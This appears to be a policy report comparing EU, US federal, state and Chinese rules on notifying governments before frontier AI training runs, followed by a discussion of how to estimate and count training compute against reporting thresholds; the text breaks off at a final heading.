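Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a notice can be very short. The company should state how much computation it expects to use, to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP), and explain how it made the estimate. In the guidelines, the Commission does not ask for a start date, a release date or a forecast of what the model will be able to do. As in the American proposal, the company sends the notice by email. Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose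 AI models*, a repost of a Commission announcement, gives the address.

### When a developer "knows"

The two weeks begin when the company knows that its model will cross the threshold, but the Act does not define that moment. The Commission's guidelines rely on the Act's preamble, which notes that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computers in advance. Because this planning happens before the large training run begins, the guidelines state that companies should estimate their total computation before starting the run and, if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, notify the Commission within two weeks. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold should track its computation and notify the Commission later if the forecast rises above it.

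The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts to study the same problem. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) divides development into six "knowledge points", and at each one a company knows more about how much computation it will use. The times given for these points are approximate and vary between companies.

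| Knowledge point | When it comes | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Early design ideas, approximate model size, the most computation it could use |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | The model's design, rough size, amount of data, a preliminary plan |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A design tested in small trial runs, and better estimates based on them |
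| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration and the computers set aside for it |
| Start of training | Day 0 | The first measurements of actual use |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | The exact total |

Erben and colleagues recommend that the duty begin at the fourth point, when the company commits its resources. By then its estimate is reliable, but it has not yet spent most of the money. They give different figures for how early this comes. They put it at days to two weeks before training in their table, write in their summary that developers typically know one to three weeks before, and assume three to four weeks when they recommend a first notice.

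The differences matter because the company then has another two weeks to file. If it uses all of that time, the Commission gets two weeks less warning than the company had. A company that knows four weeks before training starts would give the Commission two weeks' warning. If it knows only three days ahead, its notice can arrive eleven days into the run. The requirement to file "without delay" should make the notice come sooner, but it doesn't set a specific number of days.

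For the largest runs, though, the fourth point seems too late. A company only has to know that its total will exceed 10^25 FLOP. If it is planning a run of 3 × 10^26, its estimate could be 20 times too high and the model would still cross the threshold. Such a company can be confident that the run would cross the threshold months ahead, while it is still planning its infrastructure, though it may not know whether the run will go ahead at all. On a strict reading of Article 52, frontier developers might therefore owe notice much earlier than companies near the threshold. The Commission, however, asks only for an estimate before training starts, which leaves companies some room to delay the formal estimate and, with it, the two-week deadline for notice.

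The six points also assume that a company trains a model in one distinct run. Erben and colleagues expect this to become less common as companies update models continuously. For continuous updates, they suggest that a company give notice when it commits to a training program that it expects to pass the threshold within a set time.

### Models that may need no notice

Article 52 covers models intended for the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so OpenAI would probably not have had to give notice of the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. The American rule, from BIS, would have covered the prototype if the training run was large enough, whether or not OpenAI meant to sell the model.

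Internal use can still bring a model under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company also places a model on the market by using it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This test could be hard to apply to Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used for coding and generating data, because Anthropic might well say that the model was helpful for its products but not essential.

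A larger gap comes from how the Commission decides what counts as one model. It treats everything a company does to a base model after the large training run as further development of the same model. Once the company has notified the Commission of the base model, it therefore appears not to have to give notice again when it puts the model through a big new round of reinforcement learning and sells the result under a new name, even if that version is the most capable one. A different company that trains the model further takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

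### What the notice sets in motion

A company does not have to wait after giving notice, but it has extra duties if its model is above the threshold. It must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

These duties apply as soon as the model meets the threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP at constant speed reaches it a tenth of the way through, or one week into a ten-week run. The Commission also expects providers to assess risks throughout a model's life, which in its view begins with the large training run. The AI Office encourages companies to stay in informal contact during training, and an early notice gives it a reason to contact them.

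When a company gives notice, it can contest the classification of its model as posing systemic risk. It must prove that the model "exceptionally" poses no such risk, usually by arguing that it will not match the most advanced models. The European Commission expects actual or forecast test results in support, and strongly advises the company to describe the model's architecture, size, data and training methods. A company that contests the classification therefore gives the Commission far more information than one that accepts it.

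Promised safeguards do not help such a case, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage a model's risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the company a draft decision and hear its reply. The extra duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end, but the company must notify again if the facts change substantially.

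This route may become more common because models are compared with the most advanced models of the day, which keep improving, while the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it. In 2025, Erben and colleagues already thought the threshold covered older models that probably posed no systemic risk, and recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk without receiving a notice, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask it to reconsider after six months. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, but it does not have to publish the notices. Neither the Commission nor any company appears to have published a notice by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot check whether notices arrive before,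 during or after training.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to notify began on August 2, 2025. The Commission expected companies already training or planning to train a model above the threshold to notify it within two weeks of that date. For the first year, it had no power to punish companies that did not notify it. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

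Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, require a company to reduce a model's risks or recall the model from the market, and impose fines. A company that fails to notify can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office's main powers over a model do not include a general power to stop a training run.

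The Office began using its powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety, security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that providers of systemic-risk models got further questions about their extra duties. Neither account mentions a case about a late or missing notice, so companies do not yet know how strictly the Commission will read "it becomes known".

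The new powers are likely to add to tensions between the Commission and large American developers, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026). If so, a case about when a company privately knew something would be an awkward first case. Requests for documents that a company should already have are easier to defend.

### California's vetoed bill and China's filing rules

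California came close to more directly regulating the period before training. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computation to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, send that copy to the state's attorney general, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

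The bill would have made developers take precautions before training, which neither the American rule nor Article 52 does, but it would not have required them to announce a start date. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. The state's later law, SB 53, requires developers to report on individual models when they deploy them.

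China requires filings for public AI services, not for training runs. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt development that does not lead to such a service, so a company could train a very large model for its own use without filing. If a public service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The formal deadline for the algorithm filing is ten working days after the service starts, but in practice regulators have also required developers of large language models to register before launch. The rules set no compute threshold, so even a small public chatbot can need a filing.

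### The four regimes compared

| | US proposed rule (2024) | EU AI Act, Article 52 | California SB 1047 | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A current or planned run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | A model that has passed 10^25 FLOP in total, or will | A model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computation | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilize people |
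| **Deadline** | Quarterly, covering plans for the next six months | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will | Before training starts | Registration before launch in practice; algorithm filing within ten working days after it |
| **Recipient** | Bureau of Industry and Security | European Commission (AI Office) | State attorney general; redacted copy for the public | Cyberspace Administration of China |
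| **Contents** | The planned activity, then answers about training, security, weights and test results | Estimated computation and how the company calculated it | Safety and security protocol | Security assessment and details of the algorithm |
| **Penalty** | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison | Up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | For violations causing harm or imminent danger, up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, or 30% for repeat violations | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |
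| **Status** | Never final; President Trump rescinded the underlying order in January 2025 | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since August 2023 |

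## What must developers report before release in the United States?

No American law in force in December 2026 requires a developer to tell a government that it is about to start a frontier training run. California requires a public report when a company releases a frontier model, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. The federal government asks for access to models before release, but compliance is formally voluntary. Several bills in Congress would make it mandatory, and nearly all of them apply to models that already exist.

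### California's SB 53

Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that because companies have most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence, while public bodies check the claims. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better rules.

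Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects its weights, and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

A company's first report about a particular model is a transparency report, which it must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. Because a company can publish all this on launch day, state officials may not see the report before the public does.

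Deployment includes giving the model to any outside party to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A private preview for paying customers therefore triggers the report, but sending a checkpoint to safety testers does not.

Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This duty could cover a model like Anthropic's "Model 2", which customers never see. But a company that starts using a new model internally the day after one filing could wait three months to report it.

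### What "initiated" changes

SB 53 covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it. This definition determines which companies the law covers and when coverage begins, but it does not require them to report before training.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue starts its first frontier run on March 1 and plans to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The law covers the company from that day, even though the run will not pass 10^26 FLOP for weeks. The company must therefore publish a framework, report critical safety incidents and respect whistleblower protections while the model is still training. If the definition covered only finished models, a company could train its first frontier model without any of these duties.

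The company still does not have to announce the run. An official who noticed a new framework on its website might guess that there was one, but the framework does not have to name a model or a date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already trained models this large, so starting another run does not change their obligations.

Incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws define a critical safety incident more narrowly than a June 2026 federal draft does, because they require actual harm. If thieves copied partly trained weights in California, the company would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury. A security agency would therefore not have to be told of a theft before it caused harm, when early notice would help most.

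SB 53 closes the gap that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal left for companies that split their training into several runs. It counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with that of the original run.

### New York, Illinois and California's next step

New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework, report on a model when they deploy it, and send regular summaries of risks from internal use. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York also requires them to file a disclosure statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but does not cover planned training runs.

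Illinois's SB 315 also follows California's approach. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of compliance, beginning in 2028, according to *United States*, an overview of frontier AI rules by Tam, a lawyer. An auditor who reads a company's internal records might well learn about a training run, but perhaps not until a year after it started.

California may go further. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human input.

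The legislature would have to act on these proposals. Testing a model throughout training requires knowing that training has begun, so California will need some form of notice, to the state or to a private verifier, if it adopts this recommendation. Newsom has already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors.

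### The federal request for early access

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 provides for voluntary early government access to models near release, for up to 30 days. A draft in May had proposed 90 days, and companies reportedly offered 14.

Under the order, national security agencies set up a classified benchmarking process to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers are invited to discuss whether a model under development qualifies and, if it does, to give the government access before release. The government may also choose "trusted partners" to receive access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, stresses that the order does not require a license or safety test or give the government a veto, so companies keep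 control of their release dates.

A company could start that conversation during training or earlier. But benchmarks can only be run on a working model, so officials cannot determine before training starts whether a model is covered. "Up to 30 days" also sets a maximum, so a company could offer only three days.

Officials finished the framework for these reviews by August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot see which capabilities make a model "covered", what companies hand over, or what happens when testers find something alarming.

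### How voluntary is it?

In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If they are right, the United States already has a kind of pre-approval, though no statute requires it.

Neither the order nor Trump's statements since then support this. When he signed an accord with AI companies in September, he called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) interprets the accord as a move away from the scrutiny that the June order began.

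The scheme seems to have been less voluntary in practice than in the official texts. The investors and executives who complained about ad hoc access decisions in mid-2026 would have had little reason to do so if companies felt free to ignore officials. The government also has influence apart from the order, as a buyer of AI systems. WilmerHale expects parts of the voluntary scheme to enter procurement standards and contracts, which may make it hard for a company that wants federal business to refuse to take part.

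"Voluntary, with pressure" is probably a fair description. Calling it approval would require evidence that companies generally wait for permission before they release a model. The pressure does little to give officials early notice, because they can press a company only about a model they have heard of, and the June order gives companies no reason to mention one before it is nearly ready.

### The accord and its auditors

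On September 29, the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment;
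- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

Unlike most of the federal measures, the accord covers the training period. But the reports go to each company's own board, and the accord has no provision for informing the government. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

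The accord had no deadlines until December. In October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy and are due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around February 1, 2027. Its members met the companies on December 3. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31. They will also "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by January 31.

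Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with an auditor, but hardly enough to carry out an audit. If auditors follow a model from the start of training, a future law could require them to report what they learn to the government. The accord leaves room for this, since it acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed text in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which began as part of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft on June 4. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that critics objected mainly to its plan to override state laws on AI development for three years. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, none of which had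 reached the House floor as of September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The original *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced in July, is a federal bill that resembles SB 53. It requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a frontier model. If the developer deploys the model confidentially for security reasons, it can delay publication but must send the report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by the day of deployment. Large developers must also send a summary of risks from internal use every three months. They need the Under Secretary's agreement to change that schedule, whereas in California they only have to inform the state.

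A large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file, but this clause does not require it to report individual training runs before they start. The statement contains the company's names, addresses, major owners and three points of contact. It does not cover the model, the amount of computation or the start date. The company renews it once a year or when something in it changes, so it could start four training runs in a year without telling the government about any of them.

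A newcomer might not have to file before its first run. The bill gives a company 90 days to register after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, and it can't qualify until it has at least started training a frontier model. If it starts on March 1, its statement is due around May 30, about three weeks after a ten-week run would have ended. The bill also leaves out California's phrase "intends to use", so the company could argue that it did not qualify until the run had passed the threshold.

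The largest developers face closer supervision. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years must hire a licensed independent verification organization. The verifier can request records and interview staff, covers internal use as well as release, and reports to the Under Secretary at least every six months. It may well learn about planned training runs this way, but the bill does not require it to list them because its job is to judge whether the company's safety practices are adequate.

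The bill allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could therefore stop a training run, but no one would have to tell it that the run existed. A warning would most likely come from the verifier, which must alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding such a risk, but smaller developers would not have a verifier.

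The emergency power would also limit informal pressure. The bill makes this power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason.

The original bill would also bar new state obligations to disclose a model's "characteristics, capabilities, training, or deployment" where the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. That would almost certainly block a state law requiring notice of training runs, even though the bill contains no federal notice requirement to replace it.

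Trahan's revision, outlined on November 19, avoids this problem. It would override only weaker state laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico account cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The self-improvement disclosures might reveal some training plans, because a company that uses one model to build the next would have to describe that work. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

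### Bills that require testing or approval

Other bills would have someone examine the model before release. The oldest, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing program to give Congress data for later regulation. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy before putting them on the market.

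The American AI Security Act would give the government 30 days to evaluate a model before release, with a possible extension of another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, a company would instead need approval, after assessment by independent verifiers, before releasing an advanced model. Under either bill, the government would need to hear about a model before its release, but that could happen after training had finished.

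The AI Kill Switch Act would require no report before release. It would cover a system only if training cost more than $100 million in computing and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, as Broadband Breakfast reports. A new model has no sales from the previous year, so the bill would not apply until the model had been on the market for some time, unless regulators counted it as a version of an older system. Once the bill applied, companies would have 15 days to report an incident.

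### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would provide for safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, and leave states free to adopt stronger rules.

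According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and have them test models before internal deployment as well as before release. This would be a large change from the quarterly summaries, because a company could no longer start using a model like Anthropic's "Model 2" for its own research and describe the risks afterward.

SAFE also comes closer than the FRONTIER or MONITOR bills to regulating the training run itself. It would let CAISI limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow, or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". The obvious input to limit is computation, and to enforce that limit CAISI would have to know what runs a company was planning. Its evaluators would already be on site at the company. The draft could therefore lead to notice before training without a clause that requires it. But that would depend on how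 CAISI used its powers, and a future director could decide not to set any limits.

Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, but the emergency powers would start almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. A bill enacted in March 2027 would apply in full from September 2028, by which time the leading companies would probably have trained several more generations of models.

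### Who would regulate the start of training?

The Ban Superintelligence Act is the clearest exception. It would require a permit, so the government would learn about work on "advanced" AI before it began. The Romney group's 2024 framework required developers to give notice of a run without seeking permission, but no bill in this group does.

The narrower Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop new models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. CAISI could track this ability using tests and company data, without a list of training runs.

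On November 30, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation that would require companies to assess risks before training advanced models or deploying them internally, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. In October, Anthropic was circulating a much weaker draft bill, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A risk assessment before training would inform the government only if the final law required the company to submit it.

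Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. The discussion drafts are therefore best read as early proposals for that Congress, and a notice requirement would be a small addition to any of them.

In the table, "none reported" means that published accounts of a bill mention no such duty.

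| Measure | Before training | Before internal deployment | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** (in force) | No notice of a run | No advance report; regular summaries of risk assessments | Public report, by the day of release |
| **New York RAISE Act** (January 2027) | Company disclosure statement, with no details of runs | No advance report; regular summaries | Public report, by the day of release |
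| **Illinois SB 315** (January 2027) | None reported | None reported; annual audits from 2028 | Public report on the California model |
| **June 2026 executive order** (voluntary) | Nothing | Nothing | Government access for up to 30 days |
| **White House accord** (voluntary) | Nothing; internal controls apply during training | No report to government | No report to government |
| **AI Risk Evaluation Act** (2025 bill) | None reported | None reported | Energy Department testing |
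| **FRONTIER Act, original** (bill) | Company disclosure statement, with no details of runs | No advance report; quarterly summaries | Public report, by the day of release |
| **FRONTIER Act, revised** (bill) | None reported; disclosures on self-improvement may reveal plans | None reported; audits of self-improvement | No binding federal safety standard |
| **American AI Security Act** (bill) | None reported | None reported | Evaluation for 30 days, plus a possible 30; release allowed if the government is late |
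| **AI Kill Switch Act** (bill) | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| **MONITOR Act** (bill) | None reported | None reported | Government approval |
| **SAFE AI Act** (discussion draft) | No notice reported; CAISI could limit inputs to development | Government testing | Government testing; Commerce Secretary may block release |
| **Ban Superintelligence Act** (bill) | Federal permit for work on "advanced" AI | Covered by the same permit requirement | Covered by the same permit requirement |

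## Which training runs should be reported, and how could hidden ones be found?

A law that requires reports before training has to identify the important runs using only what a company knows at that stage. Most rules use a compute threshold.

### Why computation?

Belfield concedes that tying scrutiny to dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but companies often discover those capabilities only after training, or even after release. They know earlier how much computation they plan to use. As the European Commission points out, this figure combines model size and the amount of training data, so a law needs only one threshold. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders can check the figure against hardware records without seeing the model's design, and that it rises with cost, so the rules apply to the developers with the most money.

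Computation is a good trigger for reporting only if it is also related to capability. In an analysis of 231 language models that Erben and colleagues reproduce, models trained with more computation were generally better at predicting text. Computation predicts any particular skill much less well, and post-training can add a lot of skill with little extra computation. In one experiment they cite, extra training that used about 2% of the original computation raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68%.

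A loose link is tolerable for a report before training, which only has to tell the government which runs to ask about.

### Two ways to estimate a run

A developer can estimate the computation from the design of the model:

**computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Some models use only part of their network for each token, so only the active parameters count.

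The developer can also start from the hardware:

**computation = chips × peak speed × utilization × time**

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. It is typically between 20% and 60%.

Suppose a company plans a model with one trillion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, close to that of Nvidia's H100, and expects them to average 40% of that speed. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so the run takes three million seconds, or about 35 days.

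If the company uses 16 trillion tokens instead, the total falls to 9.6 × 10^25 and the run ends after 28 days. Another week of training would take it past 10^26, the threshold in California's SB 53. The EU's lower threshold would cover both versions.

Better engineering can have the same effect. A company that has booked the chips for 35 days and expects 33% utilization is planning a run of 9.9 × 10^25. If its engineers reach 40%, they can train on a fifth more data in the same time, and the total rises to 1.2 × 10^26.

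The two methods agree fairly well. Across 23 models whose developers disclosed enough detail, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. But a company can easily enter the wrong peak speed. Chips typically run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so this mistake would put the estimate off by a factor of two.

The European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute that the company believes is accurate to within 30%. A company could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, finish at 1.04 × 10^25, and discover late that it had crossed the 10^25 threshold and owed a notice. Lawmakers could prevent most of these surprises by requiring a short notice for any run planned at more than three-quarters of the threshold.

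### What counts toward the total?

The worked example has one model, one dataset and one start date. Modern development is messier, and the total computation depends on which activities a rule counts. The Commission's general principle is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues would count computation that directly updates the model's parameters or produces training material tailored to the model's current state.

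| Computation used for | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could learn from the data |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | Does not count | Does not count |
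| Experiments whose results the company discards | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training models that the company later merges | Counts for every model | Counts, with any shared base model included once |

**Reinforcement learning.** Generating a model's attempts at a task can take far more computation than training on them. For the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, Erben and colleagues estimate that searching for one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the training step would miss more than 99% of this computation. The Commission avoids this problem by counting the computation used to generate private synthetic data, and Erben and colleagues avoid it by counting the computation used to generate material that depends on the model's current state.

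In distillation, a company trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose the smaller model has 100 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens. Training it takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. If a model with a trillion active parameters generated all that text, doing so took another 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, the total is 2.6 × 10^25 if the text is private and 6 × 10^24 if it is public, although the smaller model is equally capable either way. When the stronger model belongs to another company, the developer may not know its size and can only guess how much compute was used to generate the text.

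Erben and colleagues would leave out most synthetic data for similar reasons. Their approach is easier to apply, but it would put the distilled model below the threshold in both cases. The EU AI Act's preamble also lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward the threshold, so the Commission could not easily have adopted their approach.

**Repeated fine-tuning.** Adding up all the rounds works when one company does the training, but a second company may continue it. Under the EU's one-third rule, the second company is responsible only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. If it can't find out that figure, it compares its own computation with a third of the threshold, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A company that added 5 × 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 would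 have used only a sixth of the original computation, so it would not have to give notice, even though its own training used five times the EU threshold. A reporting law could close this gap by also covering any single project that exceeds the threshold.

**Continuous training.** If a company keeps updating a model instead of training in distinct runs, the total never resets, so after one notice the government might hear nothing more about a model that changes every month. Erben and colleagues suggest a rule for the first notice, but a law would also need a rule for later ones, such as requiring a notice each time the total grows by another third.

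A training run can grow beyond its original plan. A company may plan for 16 trillion tokens, see good results in the third week and decide to continue to 20 trillion. It could not have reported the longer run before training began. A rule like the Commission's requires notice once the forecast rises above the threshold. If the company sends that notice immediately, it could still arrive about a week before the run passes 10^26 operations.

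These cases suggest defining a reportable run as any planned or ongoing training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, that the company expects to take a model's total computation past the threshold, or that would exceed the threshold by itself. The total should include the computation used to generate material specifically for the model, and the definition should apply whether or not the company intends to release the model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the EU AI Act.

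Many models perform better when they use more computation to answer a question, but that computation isn't training, so a definition of a training run wouldn't cover it.

### How many models would this cover?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that might have been. The list ends around mid-2025, so the number is higher now. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

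Only projections are available for later years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI expected around 30 by the start of 2027 on the same trends. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

If the number of models grew from 10 to 30 in a year, fewer than two new ones would appear each month, and an agency could read a detailed report on each. It could also keep a few hundred short notices on file about models above 10^25, but it could not test all of those models. The best threshold therefore depends on what the report must contain. These figures leave out models that companies never disclose, so the actual number of reports would be higher.

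Any fixed threshold covers more models every year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it despite requests from experts and EU governments. Erben and colleagues would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. One of their options is to keep the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run, which would have meant 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP after Grok-3. This would keep the number of reports manageable, but companies would find it harder to plan because a rival's run could change their obligations.

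Improving methods are also a reason to consider lowering thresholds. Developers need less computation than before to reach a given capability, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations today may match one that took more than that two years ago. If a government wants to hear only about new capabilities, it can raise the threshold as frontier models use more computation. To learn of every model that could, say, help build a weapon, it would have to lower the threshold, and would soon be dealing with hundreds of developers.

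### Could something else trigger the report?

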